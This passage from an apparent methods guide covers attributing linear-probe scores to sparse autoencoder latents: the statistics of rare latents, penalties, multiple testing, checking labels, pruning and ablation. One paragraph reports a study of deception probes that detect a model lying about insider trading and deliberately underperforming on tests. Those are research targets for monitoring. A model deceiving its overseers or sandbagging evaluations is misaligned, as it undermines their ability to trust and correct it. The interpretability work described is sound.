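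A loose threshold puts so many latents in one group that the group's total adds little information beyond the total score. Choosing groups after seeing the contributions also lets someone hide an inconvenient latent by pairing it with one of the opposite sign. It is better to fix the groups beforehand and report how much cancels inside each. A group total of 2 made of +5 and −3 is more fragile than one made of +1 and +1, because it depends on the two latents continuing to fire together.

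### Refits, second dictionaries and Shapley values

For a new probe, the bootstrap shows which contributions the training data determine. Each round samples a new training set of the same size from the original texts, with replacement, then refits the probe and recomputes the contributions for the same comparison. If the texts come in matched pairs, each round should sample whole pairs. A few hundred rounds give a range for each latent's contribution and each group's. If a group's contribution ranges from 1.8 to 2.2 while its members' contributions range from −3 to 5, only the group's is worth reporting.

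Bootstrap ranges can be too narrow because every round uses the same penalty. With an L2 penalty, two identical latents get equal weights every time, so the split between them looks stable even though the penalty alone determines it. Refitting at several penalty strengths better shows how the split depends on the penalty. For an existing probe, refits show only whether another probe trained for the same purpose would have used the same latents.

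Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, varied the number of candidate latents instead. They wanted to find which features of a text make, for instance, a public comment at a council meeting seem civil. They standardised the latents, kept the 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 whose means differed most between classes, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to each set. The coefficients are biased and change with the number of latents, so the researchers ranked each latent by its median position across the fits, which they call persistence. A latent's high rank therefore doesn't depend on one particular fit. But persistence can undervalue two latents that are active together. If L1 picks one in some fits and the other in the rest, both may get a poor median position even though every fit used the signal they share.

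Repeating the attribution with a second SAE tests whether the result depends on the dictionary. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* gives a sensible rule for choosing the second SAE. It should come from the same point in the model, with a different width and the closest average number of active latents to the original's. The rule excludes any SAE that leaves more than half the variance unexplained, or more than twice as much as the original does. It excluded the candidate for GPT-2, which left 73% unexplained when the limit was 28%. The comparison must then be between groups of latents, matched by decoder direction or by the texts on which they fire. Agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, since two SAEs trained for sparsity on similar text may absorb and mix the same concepts.

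Conditional Shapley values share credit among correlated inputs, so the split between identical latents is no longer arbitrary. Once A is known, B adds nothing, and vice versa, so each gets half the credit, which is +1 for all three probes. Interventional Shapley values are computed by changing one latent while holding the others fixed, even if the combination never occurs in real text. For a linear probe, they equal v_i Δz_i relative to the average text, so the split still depends on the weights.

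Conditional values are stable, but for the earlier probe with weights of 2 and 0, they give credit to a latent that doesn't contribute to the score. They also require an estimate of how thousands of latents depend on one another, and a poor estimate would make the attributions arbitrary in a different way.

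## Latents that are rarely active

Most latents are zero on most inputs, so a latent's average activation may depend on a few texts. If the probe was fitted on latents, the latent's weight may depend on the same few texts. Either problem can make the latent's contribution to the score unreliable, even when the arithmetic is right.

### How often latents fire

If an SAE keeps 50 latents active on each token, the average firing rate is 50 divided by the number of latents, or about 0.3% for an SAE with 16,384 latents and 0.04% for one with 131,072. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes SAEs of this kind for Llama-3.1-8B, reports lower firing rates in wider SAEs. It treats an SAE as satisfactory if about 10% of its latents never fire in 100,000 tokens. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compares three types of SAE with 32 active latents per token. The median latent fired on 0.24%, 0.43%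 or 1.10% of tokens, depending on the type. If a probe reads only the last token of each text, a latent with a firing rate of 0.24% would be active on two or three of the tokens it reads from 1,000 texts.

How often a latent fires depends partly on the text. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) mentions a latent that fired at more than 50 positions in one sequence and at none in another. Counting firings in the texts being compared is therefore better than relying on a published rate.

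### Six firings in 2,000 texts

Suppose a latent fires at strength 10 on 5 of 1,000 positive texts and 1 of 1,000 negative texts. Its average activation is 0.05 on positive texts and 0.01 on negative ones, a difference of 0.04. If its probe weight is 2, it contributes 0.08 to the gap between the classes.

The latent adds 2 × 10 = 20 to the score of each text where it fires. The whole gap between toxic and harmless comments in the earlier example was 2.50, so on that scale this latent would determine the probe's answer on all six texts, probably causing a false positive on the negative one. But it would still rank near the bottom by contribution to the class gap, as with the rare slur.

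The 0.08 is also very uncertain. The standard error of a difference between two averages, which is the typical size of its sampling error, is

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s is the standard deviation of the latent's activation within a class and n is the number of texts. Here s is 0.71 for the positive texts and 0.32 for the negative ones, which gives a standard error of about 0.024 for the change and 0.05 for the contribution. Two standard errors either side of 0.08 is a range from about −0.02 to 0.18, so even the sign is in doubt.

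Counting the firings leads to the same conclusion. If the latent were unrelated to the class, each of its six firings would be about equally likely to fall in either class. A split at least as uneven as five to one would then occur in 14 of the 64 possible sequences, or 22% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which accounts for the fixed class sizes, also gives a p-value of about 0.2. A t-test on the activations gives about 0.1, but it relies on a normal approximation that is poor with six firings.

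The formula implies that if a rare latent always fires at the same strength, the relative error of its average in a group is about 1/√k, where k is the number of firings in the group. Five firings give an error of about 45%, and 100 firings give 10%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference in this example at the usual 5% significance level would require roughly 3,000 texts in each class.

How much the weight depends on the six texts varies with the type of probe. For a probe on activations, the weight is w·d_i, where w is learned from all the training texts. The weight is therefore well defined however rarely the latent fires, although training has hardly tested whether adding 20 to the score of such a text improves the prediction. For a probe on latents, the weight is learned almost entirely from the six texts. A logistic regression on this latent alone would give it a weight of only 0.16,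 so each firing would add 1.6 to the score. A probe with many latents could give it a weight of 2 if other latents offset the increase in the one negative text's score, but the weight would then depend heavily on that single text.

When there are few positive texts, each latent can be active on only a few of them. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes for spam and dishonesty on 1 to 10 positive examples. For the five best probes, adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples raised the average AUC by about 0.05 compared with using equal numbers of each class. A probe can therefore work reasonably well with very few positives, but an attribution based on the same few texts can depend heavily on one of them. With five positives, a latent that activates at 10 on one text and 0 on the others has an average of 2.0, which drops to 0 without that text. Adding negative texts shrinks only the second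 term of the standard error.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional positive examples from the real ones. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped the probes about as much as doubling the real examples would have. However, some of the generated texts were very similar, and a latent's firings on near-copies should not count as separate evidence.

### What fitting does to rare latents

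Suppose the latent had fired on the five positive texts and on no negative ones. Raising its weight would improve the predicted probabilities for those five texts and leave every other prediction unchanged. Without a penalty, the fit would keep improving as the weight grew, so the best weight would be infinite, a problem statisticians call separation.

The formula for one yes-or-no input, which *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?* sets out, makes the problem plain. The logistic regression weight is

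log [(positives that fire × negatives that don't) / (negatives that fire × positives that don't)]

and with no firings on negative texts, the denominator is zero. *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* warns that software may still report a finite weight in such cases, but its size depends on when the program stops iterating.

Separation is common among rare latents. A latent that is unrelated to the class and fires on three texts has a 25% chance of firing in only one class. A combination of latents can also separate the classes, and some combination usually does when a probe has more latents than training texts.

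A penalty on large weights prevents the divergence. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* describes David Firth's penalty, which always gives finite weights. For a single yes-or-no input, it is equivalent to adding half a text to each of the four counts, one for each combination of input and label. If the latent fires on five positive texts and no negative ones, the weight is then about 0.24 per unit of activation. The size of this weight depends on the penalty as well as the data.

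The usual L1 and L2 penalties shrink the weights of rare latents more than those of common ones. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, derive this for linear regression on inputs that are either 0 or 1. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the data contain no noise and the true weight β is positive, the fitted weights are

L2: β · nv / (nv + λ)

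L1: max(β · nv − λ, 0) / nv

where n is the number of texts, λ is the strength of the penalty and v is the input's variance. For an input that equals 1 on a share q of the texts, v = q(1 − q). The table applies the formulas to 2,000 texts, a true weight of 1 and a penalty of 10.

| Share of texts where the input is 1 | Fitted weight, L2 | Fitted weight, L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
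| 0.3% | 0.37 | 0 |

All three inputs have the same true effect, but the L1 fit drops the rarest one. Firing strength also matters because it affects the variance. An input that is 10 instead of 1 when active has 100 times the variance, and the rarest input would then keep about 98% of its weight under either penalty. When latents are unscaled, the penalties therefore shrink the weights of rare, weakly firing latents the most.

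Standardising the latents removes this dependence for L2 and reduces it for L1, but it gives a rare latent a very large value whenever it fires. The latent in the example has a standard deviation of about 0.55 over all 2,000 texts, so a firing at 10 is about 18 standard deviations above the average. A weight of 0.1 on the standardised latent therefore adds 1.8 to the score of a text where the latent fires, even though the weight looks negligible in a list.

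The weights also become less stable. Larsson and Wallin simulated 500 observations of 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, 20 of which had the same true weight but differed in how evenly they were split between 0 and 1. The most uneven of these 20 had its less common value in just five observations. Without scaling, the L1 fit consistently gave it a weight of zero. Stronger scaling reduced the bias but made its weight vary more from run to run. The choice of scaling can also change which inputs get the largest weights. In a real data set called triazines, the five inputs with the largest weights after standardising all got a weight of zero when Larsson and Wallin instead divided each input by its largest value. These results are for linear regression, but logistic regression uses the same penalties and depends on scale in the same way.

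More data helps only if the latent fires on more examples. *Rare Feature Selection in High Dimensions* (Yan and Bien, 2018) proves for ordinary linear regression that if an input is non-zero on a fixed number of cases, its estimated weight never converges to the true value, however many other cases are added. To estimate the weight of a latent for a rare slur accurately, one would need more comments containing that slur.

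### Picking winners from thousands of latents

Suppose 10,000 latents each fire at strength 10 on six of the 2,000 texts, and none of them is related to the class. By chance, about 1,100 of them would fire on at least five positive texts, like the latent in the example, and about 150 of those would fire only on positive texts. These 150 would come first in a ranking by change in activation, each with a change of 0.06, but their average change on new texts would be close to zero.

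Choosing latents and measuring their contributions on the same texts exaggerates those contributions. This applies even to informative latents, because those whose contributions are overestimated by chance are more likely to rank near the top.

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence when testing many latents. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for latents that distinguish GPT-2's failures from its successes. The model had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, and it failed on 61 of 300 prompts. They tested all 24,576 latents of an SAE at one layer and applied the Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. Under this correction, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/24,576, or about 0.000002, and the threshold rises slightly for each successive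 p-value.

A total of 146 latents passed. The one with the largest normalised difference fired on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes. Its automatic label was about cryptographic keys, and it fired almost only on the 45 prompts in which someone hands over "the keys". The model got nearly all of these prompts wrong. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi left them out, only 5 latents passed. The drop is partly due to lower statistical power, since only 19 failures remained, but it also suggests that most of the 146 latents reflected the word "keys".

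Forty-two firings can be much weaker evidence than they appear if they all come from the same phrase. Holm's correction limits false positives from testing many latents, but it doesn't account for this dependence between firings or make the order of the latents reliable. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi regenerated the prompts with different random seeds, the "keys" latent ranked first in only one of five runs, although prompts about keys caused most of the problems in every run.

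The Holm correction is also very strict for rare latents. With two classes of equal size, a latent must fire at least 20 times, all in the same class, for an exact test to reach the threshold for the smallest of 24,576 p-values. A latent that fires fewer times cannot be the first to pass, however informative it is.

A less strict aim is to limit the expected share of false positives among the selected latents. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with knockoffs. For each latent, one generates a fake latent with the same pattern of correlations but no connection to the label beyond what the real latents provide. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty then gets the real and fake latents together, and each real latent is compared with its fake through

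W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

Uninformative latents should have negative values of W as often as positive ones, so the number of very negative values is an estimate of how many very positive ones are due to chance. Enkhbayar set the threshold to keep the expected share of false positives at or below 10%.

Enkhbayar applied the method to Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar first kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation out of 32,768, and the method selected 129 of these. It therefore never tested most of the rarely active latents, which Enkhbayar acknowledges as a limitation. One of the top ten latents fired on only 5.2% of inputs, but that is still far more often than the typical latent.

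A latent can miss the threshold just because the evidence for it is weak, so it doesn't follow that the other 75% of the tested latents are noise or spurious correlations, as Enkhbayar concludes. The 10% guarantee also depends on how closely the fakes resemble the real latents. Enkhbayar drew the fakes from a normal distribution, which is a poor match for a latent that is zero on most texts and occasionally jumps to 10.

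A simpler safeguard against exaggeration is to select latents on one set of texts and measure their contributions on a held-out set. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* selects latents on 7,063 prompts and measures their effects on 1,755 others. (For one of its selection methods, it also applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure within each task to limit the expected share of false positives.) Latents chosen by their estimated effect on the model's answer had larger effects on the new prompts than latents chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights. Because the prompts were new, this advantage can't come from selecting and measuring on the same data.

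Splitting the texts has the drawback of leaving even fewer firings to measure. If a fifth of the texts are held out, a latent with six firings will have about one in the held-out set. The held-out texts can then show that the latent's contribution is uncertain, but can't provide a precise estimate of it.

### What to check before trusting a rare latent

1. Print the number of firings in each group beside every contribution. "0.08, from 5 of 1,000 and 1 of 1,000" is much more informative than "0.08". Count near-copies and texts from the same template together.
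2. Set a minimum count before looking at the results. With equal classes, a latent that fires on five texts can't reach a p-value of 0.05 even if all five are in one class, so six is a bare minimum for a latent chosen in advance. A latent picked from tens of thousands needs about 20.
3. Separate the firing rate from the strength when active. Average activation is one multiplied by the other. A change of 0.04 can come from a few extra firings at 10, or from a latent that fires on half the texts in both classes, at 2.08 in one and 2.00 in the other.
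4. Shuffle the labels, refit the probe, recompute all the contributions and record the largest. A few hundred repetitions show how large the top contribution gets by chance, given the number of latents and the correlations among them. For a probe already in use, keep its weights and shuffle only which group each text belongs to. With matched pairs, swap labels only within a pair.
5. Rank the contributions for individual texts as well as for the groups. The latent in the example would come at or near the top of six lists out of 2,000. Reading those six texts is a quick way to find out whether it responds to something sensible.

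If a latent fires on only one negative text, about 37% of bootstrap resamples won't include that text. In those resamples, an unpenalised fit has no finite weight for the latent, and a penalised fit may give it a much larger weight than in the others. A very wide or two-humped distribution of the latent's contributions across resamples is a sign that this has happened.

### What a minimum count discards

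A minimum count removes latents because there is too little evidence about them, and some of them will be important. Yan and Bien give the example of "ghastly", which rarely appears in hotel reviews but leaves little doubt about the reviewer's opinion. In their data, more than 95% of the 7,787 adjectives appeared in fewer than 5% of reviews, so a cut-off at that level would have discarded nearly all of them. This is a particular problem for a monitor, which may be meant to catch something that almost never happens.

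*ContextBench* (2025), which tests methods for rewriting text so that it activates a chosen latent, leaves out latents that fire less than 0.001% or more than 2% of the time because the results would be hard to interpret. This works for a benchmark, which can choose its latents, but an attribution has to account for the whole score, and rare latents can together make up a good part of it. If 1,000 latents each fire on 0.3% of texts, a text activates three of them on average.

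It is therefore better to keep the rare latents in the sum and report their total as a single entry. The contributions then still add up to the score gap, and a large total shows that the named latents leave out much of it.

Grouping rare latents can recover some of the detail. Yan and Bien add up the counts of words with similar meanings, such as "horrid", "hideous" and "awful", using a tree of related words built from other data. They prove that in some settings, an L1 fit on the separate words can't reliably find the right ones at any penalty strength, while the same fit on correctly grouped words can. Eight latents for different insults that each fire on six texts would together fire on up to 48, enough to estimate the group's contribution, though each latent's own contribution would remain uncertain. The groups have to come from decoder directions or labels, because six texts per latent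 are too few to estimate how the latents' activations correlate.

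## Reading the ranked latents

Sorting the contributions gives a list of numbered latents with automatic labels, and the first few labels may describe only a small part of the probe. The probe in *making linear probes interpretable* distinguishes sentences about AI and computers from sentences about people, such as "Students learn patterns from textbooks". The post summarizes the probe as technology and code minus emotions and superstitions. But the nine latents behind this summary account for only 37% of the total absolute weight. The summary also omits a latent for "humanity and human characteristics", which raises the AI score.

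### How many latents make up the gap

A useful first step is to count how many latents it takes to reach 80% of the score gap, starting with the largest contribution. In the toxicity example the gap was 2.50, so 80% is 2.00. Two latents are enough: insults contribute 1.60 and the lack of thanks and praise 0.40. The AI probe needs 34 of its 82 latents to reach 80% of its total absolute weight, so a handful of labels can't describe it. (The post gives weights, not contributions.)

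The running total can mislead when contributions have both signs. If they are +5, −3, +0.3 and +0.2, the gap is 2.5 and the first latent alone supplies 200% of it. It is safer to count latents until their absolute contributions reach 80% of the absolute total, which is 8.5 here. Reporting the gap beside the absolute total shows how much cancels.

The count also depends on the dictionary. When the insult latent is split into eight, as in the earlier example, reaching 2.00 takes nine latents instead of two, so it's worth counting again after grouping related latents.

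Some concepts may produce long lists of latents regardless of which dictionary is used. Palit and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the influence on a probe's score is among transcoder units. The coefficient is 0 when every unit has the same influence and close to 1 when one unit has nearly all of it. Influence was more concentrated in layers where the toxicity probe was accurate than in layers where it was not. The pattern was weaker for truthfulness, and they take this as a sign that the model spreads truthfulness over more units.

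An average over all texts also undervalues latents that rarely fire. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) therefore reports each latent's effect on a classifier both averaged over every sentence and averaged over only the sentences that activate it. In the toxicity example, reporting both averages would keep a reader from dismissing the rare slur or mistaking it for a main cause of the gap.

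### Checking labels on the probe's own data

Automatic labels usually come from web text, and a latent may fire on the probe's data for a different reason. For example, a latent labeled "cryptographic keys" fired when someone handed over "the keys". The best check is to read the texts in the probe's data on which the latent fires.

Those texts should cover several activation strengths. To generate labels, Smith and colleagues show a language model a latent's strongest examples, a sample from each activation quantile, and random texts that don't activate it. Suppose a latent's strongest web examples are slurs, at an activation of 8, but in the probe's data it mostly fires at around 1, on mild teasing. The contribution then comes from the teasing, so "slurs" is the wrong name for it. Smith and colleagues also warn that readers often can't make sense of weak activations. In that case, calling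 the latent unclear is better than naming it after its strongest examples.

Checking where a latent fires in the probe's own data can also show that its label overstates what it detects. Palit and colleagues found a unit in their sentiment graphs that fires on positive superlatives, even when those words are part of a proper name and express no opinion.

Le Bail and colleagues automate part of this check. They take all the sentences in a test set that activate a latent, turn each into a vector with a separate model, Sentence-BERT, and average the cosine similarity over every pair. A high average suggests that the sentences share a topic. But in a narrow data set, such as film reviews, even random pairs are similar, so the average should be compared with the average for random pairs. The measure can also miss latents that respond to form. For example, a latent for question marks has a clear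 meaning, but the sentences that activate it may have nothing else in common.

Some labels are worth more effort than others. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting interpretability grades by how often each latent fires, because an unclear latent that fires constantly does more harm than one that rarely fires. For a ranked list, the natural weight is each latent's contribution. Reporting that the latents with confirmed labels supply 70% of the gap is more informative than reporting that 12 of 20 labels were right.

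### From labels to a statement

Grouping latents by correlation or decoder direction deals with arbitrary splits in the dictionary, but describing what the probe responds to also requires grouping them by meaning. For a toxicity probe, a sensible start is four groups: toxic content itself, such as insults and slurs; things that often accompany it, such as addressing the reader as "you"; format, such as length and final punctuation; and latents that nobody can interpret. The person sorting the latents should not see their contributions, because they may be tempted to find a plausible meaning for a latent near the top. The contributions of the uninterpretable latents should be totaled separately.

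For the toxicity example, one could write, "For these comments and this SAE, insults account for 64% of the gap between the probe's mean scores on toxic and harmless comments, and the absence of thanks and praise accounts for 16%. Other latents account for 8%, and the SAE leaves 12% unexplained."

The ranked list describes one probe's score, so it doesn't show that the model represents toxicity as insults. The averages would differ with other comments, another SAE might divide the signal differently, and another probe might not use the insult latents.

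### Dataset faults and surface cues

Ranked latents have often reflected the training data more than the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the best single latent on each of their tasks. They found a latent that distinguished ChatGPT's texts from human ones with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on periods and other punctuation, which led them to the difference in final punctuation described earlier. The best latent for recognising headlines from Barack Obama's presidency had an AUC of 0.782 and a label about strings of numbers. They call this latent spurious, but its label could also be wrong, as with the Italian latent.

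Kantamneni and colleagues also found errors in CoLA, a widely used dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent with an AUC of 0.76 seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where its activation didn't match the label did look ungrammatical. They then had three language models label 1,000 random sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the original labels. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so some of the 25% may be the models' errors.

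On sentences where the vote differed from the label, the single-latent classifier matched the vote most often, followed by a probe on 128 latents and then logistic regression on activations. This is probably because a flexible probe partly learns the wrong labels, while a single-latent classifier has little capacity to fit them.

However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that they could have discovered both faults without an SAE. Most of the sentences that logistic regression marked as ungrammatical but the dataset labeled as grammatical were also ungrammatical. Running the other probe on ordinary text also showed that it relied on punctuation. The practical advantage of latents was that public websites already had labels and examples for them.

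Smith and colleagues had a similar experience with harmful requests. In an early version of their data, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests appeared to respond to question marks. The harmful requests were all instructions, so only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences, such as closing brackets, before running their main comparison. They aren't sure they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, but they expect that reading a probe's top-scoring texts would also have revealed it. Because the problem is in the data, researchers can also use one model's SAE to check data meant for another model that has no SAE.

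Palit and colleagues (2026) found several cues of this kind. One is the sentiment unit that fires similarly on positive and negative film reviews. Another unit, which fires on phrases like "formal or casual", appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and no memorisation prompts. The reasoning prompts came from a data set of multi-step questions, so the unit may appear in their graphs only because many of those questions involve comparisons.

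The film-review unit would contribute almost nothing to the gap between the classes. It stands out only when units are ranked by how often they appear or how well they predict scores. The comparison unit would stay near the top of a ranking by contribution if its presence reflects a difference in activation at the layer the probe reads and its weight isn't small. Multiplying a unit's weight by the change in its activation removes cues that both classes share, but not cues that correlate with the label.

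For truthfulness, one of the most informative units fires on place names. Palit and colleagues call it a falsehood detector because the false statements include ones like "The Capital of France is Berlin". But the true statements about capitals also contain place names. Unless the unit fires more strongly on the false statements, which is easy to check, firing on place names doesn't explain how it could distinguish them from the true ones.

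In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using 231 honest or deceptive answers from role-play scenarios. Instead of latents, they used the 100 principal components along which the training activations varied most. A language model read the eight highest and eight lowest examples for each component, described the contrast between them, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception in other settings.

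No component got a rating above 6. Of the five with the largest weights in the probe, four got only 3 or 4, because they seemed to depend on cues such as an explicit "No" or a forceful style. These ratings are rough. For example, one component that contrasts denial with admission got a 4 for relying on "Yes" and "No", while another with nearly the same description and the same weakness got a 6.

Surface cues can also be tested for more directly, without a sparse autoencoder. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) correlates its probes' predictions with surface features of the text, and also fits a regression on those features alone. The correlations were low and the probes were much more accurate than the regression, which is good evidence that the probes also use other information. The test covers only the cues that someone thought to include,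 and a ranked list of latents is a good source of cues to try.

### Removing latents and testing on shifted data

If a list contains latents that have nothing to do with the property, one can remove them from the probe. For a set R of unwanted latents, the edited score is

s′ = s − Σ v_i z_i, summed over the latents in R

For a probe on latents, this is the same as setting those weights to zero. For a probe on activations, v_i is w·d_i, and the score still includes the error term, along with any part of the cue that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The edit also shifts the typical score, so the threshold needs resetting.

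Accuracy on the original test set is a poor measure of success, because the cue predicts the label there and removing it may well lower accuracy. The test has to use texts in which the cue predicts the wrong label, such as harmful requests phrased as questions.

The idea comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They designed the method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), for cases where the cue and the label always occur together in the available training data. They trained linear classifiers on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

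Marks and colleagues estimated which latents, across the layers of each model, most affected the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and found 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. They read examples for each latent, judged 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero while the model ran. They then retrained the classifier on the same one-sided data. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set in percent. "Gender" is how well the classifier's output predicts gender, ideally 50%, and "worst" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

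| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random latents removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Irrelevant latents removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

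The edited and retrained classifiers performed nearly as well as ones trained on balanced data. Removing the same number of random latents had no effect, so the choice of latents mattered. Retraining worked even though gender still predicted every training label perfectly. If much usable information about gender had survived the edit, the new classifier would probably have used it.

The case was favourable, though, because gender is easy to recognise in a latent's examples and most subtler cues won't be. The edit also removed all but 3 of Gemma's 46 latents. SHIFT changes the model's computation upstream of the classifier, so deleting terms from an existing probe's score, as in the formula above, may work less well.

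Later attempts to choose parts of a probe by their descriptions have had smaller or mixed effects. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose pruning barely helped on the translated "living room" prompts, also tried it on two other tasks. Each probe started with eight latents, which a language model ranked by the relevance of their labels. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.052 on a logical entailment task. For recognising politicians among historical figures, the paper reports a rise of 0.077 but concludes that the task needs all eight latents. That conclusion would make sense only if the AUC had fallen.

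Yoo and Skapars had more success with the deception probe. They kept the 19 components that got a 6 in each of two rating runs and retrained the probe on them. The AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 for detecting a trader's lies in a report about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 for detecting deliberate underperformance on tests. A search that used labelled examples from the new data reached 0.929 and 0.832, so better choices of components were available, especially for underperformance. The 19 components with the most variance did worse than the chosen ones, as did the remaining 81. A random set of 19 would also have been a useful control, because dropping most of the components that the original probe relied on might help by itself.

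Smith and colleagues considered pruning suspicious latents too, but argued that they had in effect already done so by cleaning the data. When new training data are easy to make, cleaning is probably better than pruning. It also removes the part of a cue that no latent captures, and it works for any kind of probe.

### Other ways to explain the same probe

The simplest alternative to a list of latents is to run the probe over a large amount of text and read the passages with the highest scores. This needs no SAE and uses the whole activation, including the part an SAE would leave in its error term. Its main drawback, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, is that it shows only the most prominent pattern, while latents can separate several.

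In the toxicity example, the highest-scoring comments would probably be those with the rare slur, which contributes almost nothing to the gap between the averages. A reader of these comments would also be unlikely to guess that the lack of thanks and praise adds 0.40. Still, reading them is a quick and good way to check the list. If the comments share something that none of the leading latents describes, the SAE may not have a latent for it.

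Leask and Al Moubayed explain a probe through examples in a different way. They rewrite its direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's own activations and report that it still performs the task. If h_1 to h_10 are those activations and c_1 to c_10 their weights, then

w ≈ Σ c_j h_j, so w·h ≈ Σ c_j (h_j·h)

Each term measures how closely a new text's activation aligns with a stored one, so the score is high when the text resembles the examples with positive weights more than those with negative weights. This method also doesn't use the SAE, so it avoids the SAE's reconstruction error. But an activation reflects everything about its text at that point, including topic, tone and punctuation, and the reader has to guess which of these the match depends on. A latent at least gives the reader a hypothesis to test. Ten activations also can't reproduce most directions exactly, so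 the rewritten probe may score some texts differently from the original even if it performs the task equally well.

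## Ablating the attributed latents

Contributions show which latents produce a probe's score, but the model may not use those latents when it answers. Researchers test this by ablation, removing the latents partway through the model's computation.

### The procedure

1. Choose the set S of latents to remove, and keep some texts aside for the measurements.
2. Run the model on those texts. At the layer the probe reads, subtract the latents' part of the activation and let the model continue from the result:

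   h̃ = h − Σ z_i d_i, summed over the latents in S

3. Record the change in the probe's score. Separately, record the change in the model's output, such as how often it gives a different answer.
4. Repeat both measurements with random sets of the same number of latents.
5. Check that the outputs are still well formed. If the model starts producing gibberish, the ablation has damaged it in general, and a changed answer says little about these latents.

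Subtracting from h leaves the SAE's error in place. Running the model from an edited reconstruction would also remove the error. Marks and colleagues found that removing the errors from the activations passed between layers severely disrupted Pythia-70M. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) edits the reconstruction and adds the original error back, which is equivalent to subtracting from h.

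Subtracting the latents only at the last token is enough to change a last-token probe's score, but the model can still use the same latents at earlier tokens. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* removes each latent at every position except the first.

An ablation matches a latent's contribution when it sets the latent to the value the contribution was measured against, whether that is zero or another reference value r_i. Subtracting (z_i − r_i) d_i from the activation sets the latent to r_i. In the toxicity example, the new comment contained no thanks or praise, which raised its score by 0.60 compared with harmless comments. Zero-ablating the latent for thanks and praise does nothing, because it is already at zero. Setting it to 0.6, its average on harmless comments, lowers the score by 0.60. A reference value is also safer for the latent that is at 4.0 on every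 comment, since setting that latent to zero would create an activation unlike those the model normally produces.

### What a change in the probe's score shows

If the probe stays fixed and reads the layer where the ablation happens, removing latents from the activation is the same as deleting their terms from the score. The change follows from the formula, so nobody needs to run the model to find it. Removing the insult latent from the new comment lowers its score by exactly 2.00. A different result would point to a bug, such as an SAE from the wrong layer. The match is therefore no independent evidence that the probe depends on insults. What the measurement does add is the number of yes-or-no decisions that change, which depends on how close the scores are to the threshold. (For the code probe discussed earlier, this number was tiny because most of the score was in the error.)

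In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) rank latents by their contribution to the gap between the classes' mean scores and remove the top ones. They automate the earlier experiment with professors and nurses, using a single SAE. On Pythia-70M, the best ablation raised the probe's accuracy for profession from 72% to 91% and lowered its accuracy for gender from 77% to 52%. The probe on Gemma-2-2B had mostly learned profession instead, so they removed the profession latents, which raised its accuracy for gender from 64% to 83% and lowered its accuracy for profession from 86% to 65%.

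These tests were meant for comparing SAEs, and *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE benchmarks, includes them, but they seem to compare SAEs poorly. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, built artificial activations from known directions and an SAE whose latents matched those directions perfectly. When ten latents were removed, this SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. When 500 were removed, better SAEs tended to score worse. So a large change in a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the latents are good, although the arithmetic for any particular probe still holds.

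Refitting the probe after the ablation tests whether the remaining activation still contains enough information to predict the label. Suppose latents A and B always have the same activation, and a probe gives them weights of 2 and 0. Removing A removes the whole signal from the fixed probe, but a refitted probe can put a weight of 2 on B and produce the same score. Someone who looked only at the refitted probe would conclude that A didn't matter, although the original probe depended on it completely.

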